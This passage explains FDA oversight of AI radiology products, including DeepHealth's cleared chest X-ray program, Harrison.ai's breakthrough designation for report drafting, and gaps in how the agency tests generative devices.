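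Companies are now building medical products on similar technology. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth program that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays and is built on a foundation model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In November, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the FDA's breakthrough designation. The designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit the maker to sell the product.

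As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the FDA revised its guidance in January, the American College of Radiology noted that online services that interpret medical images directly for consumers generally need the agency's permission too. The FDA has asked for public comments on how it should test generative products before sale and monitor them afterwards. A program that writes a whole report can make many more kinds of error than one that gives a single score, and the existing 510(k) tests mostly cover one finding at a time.
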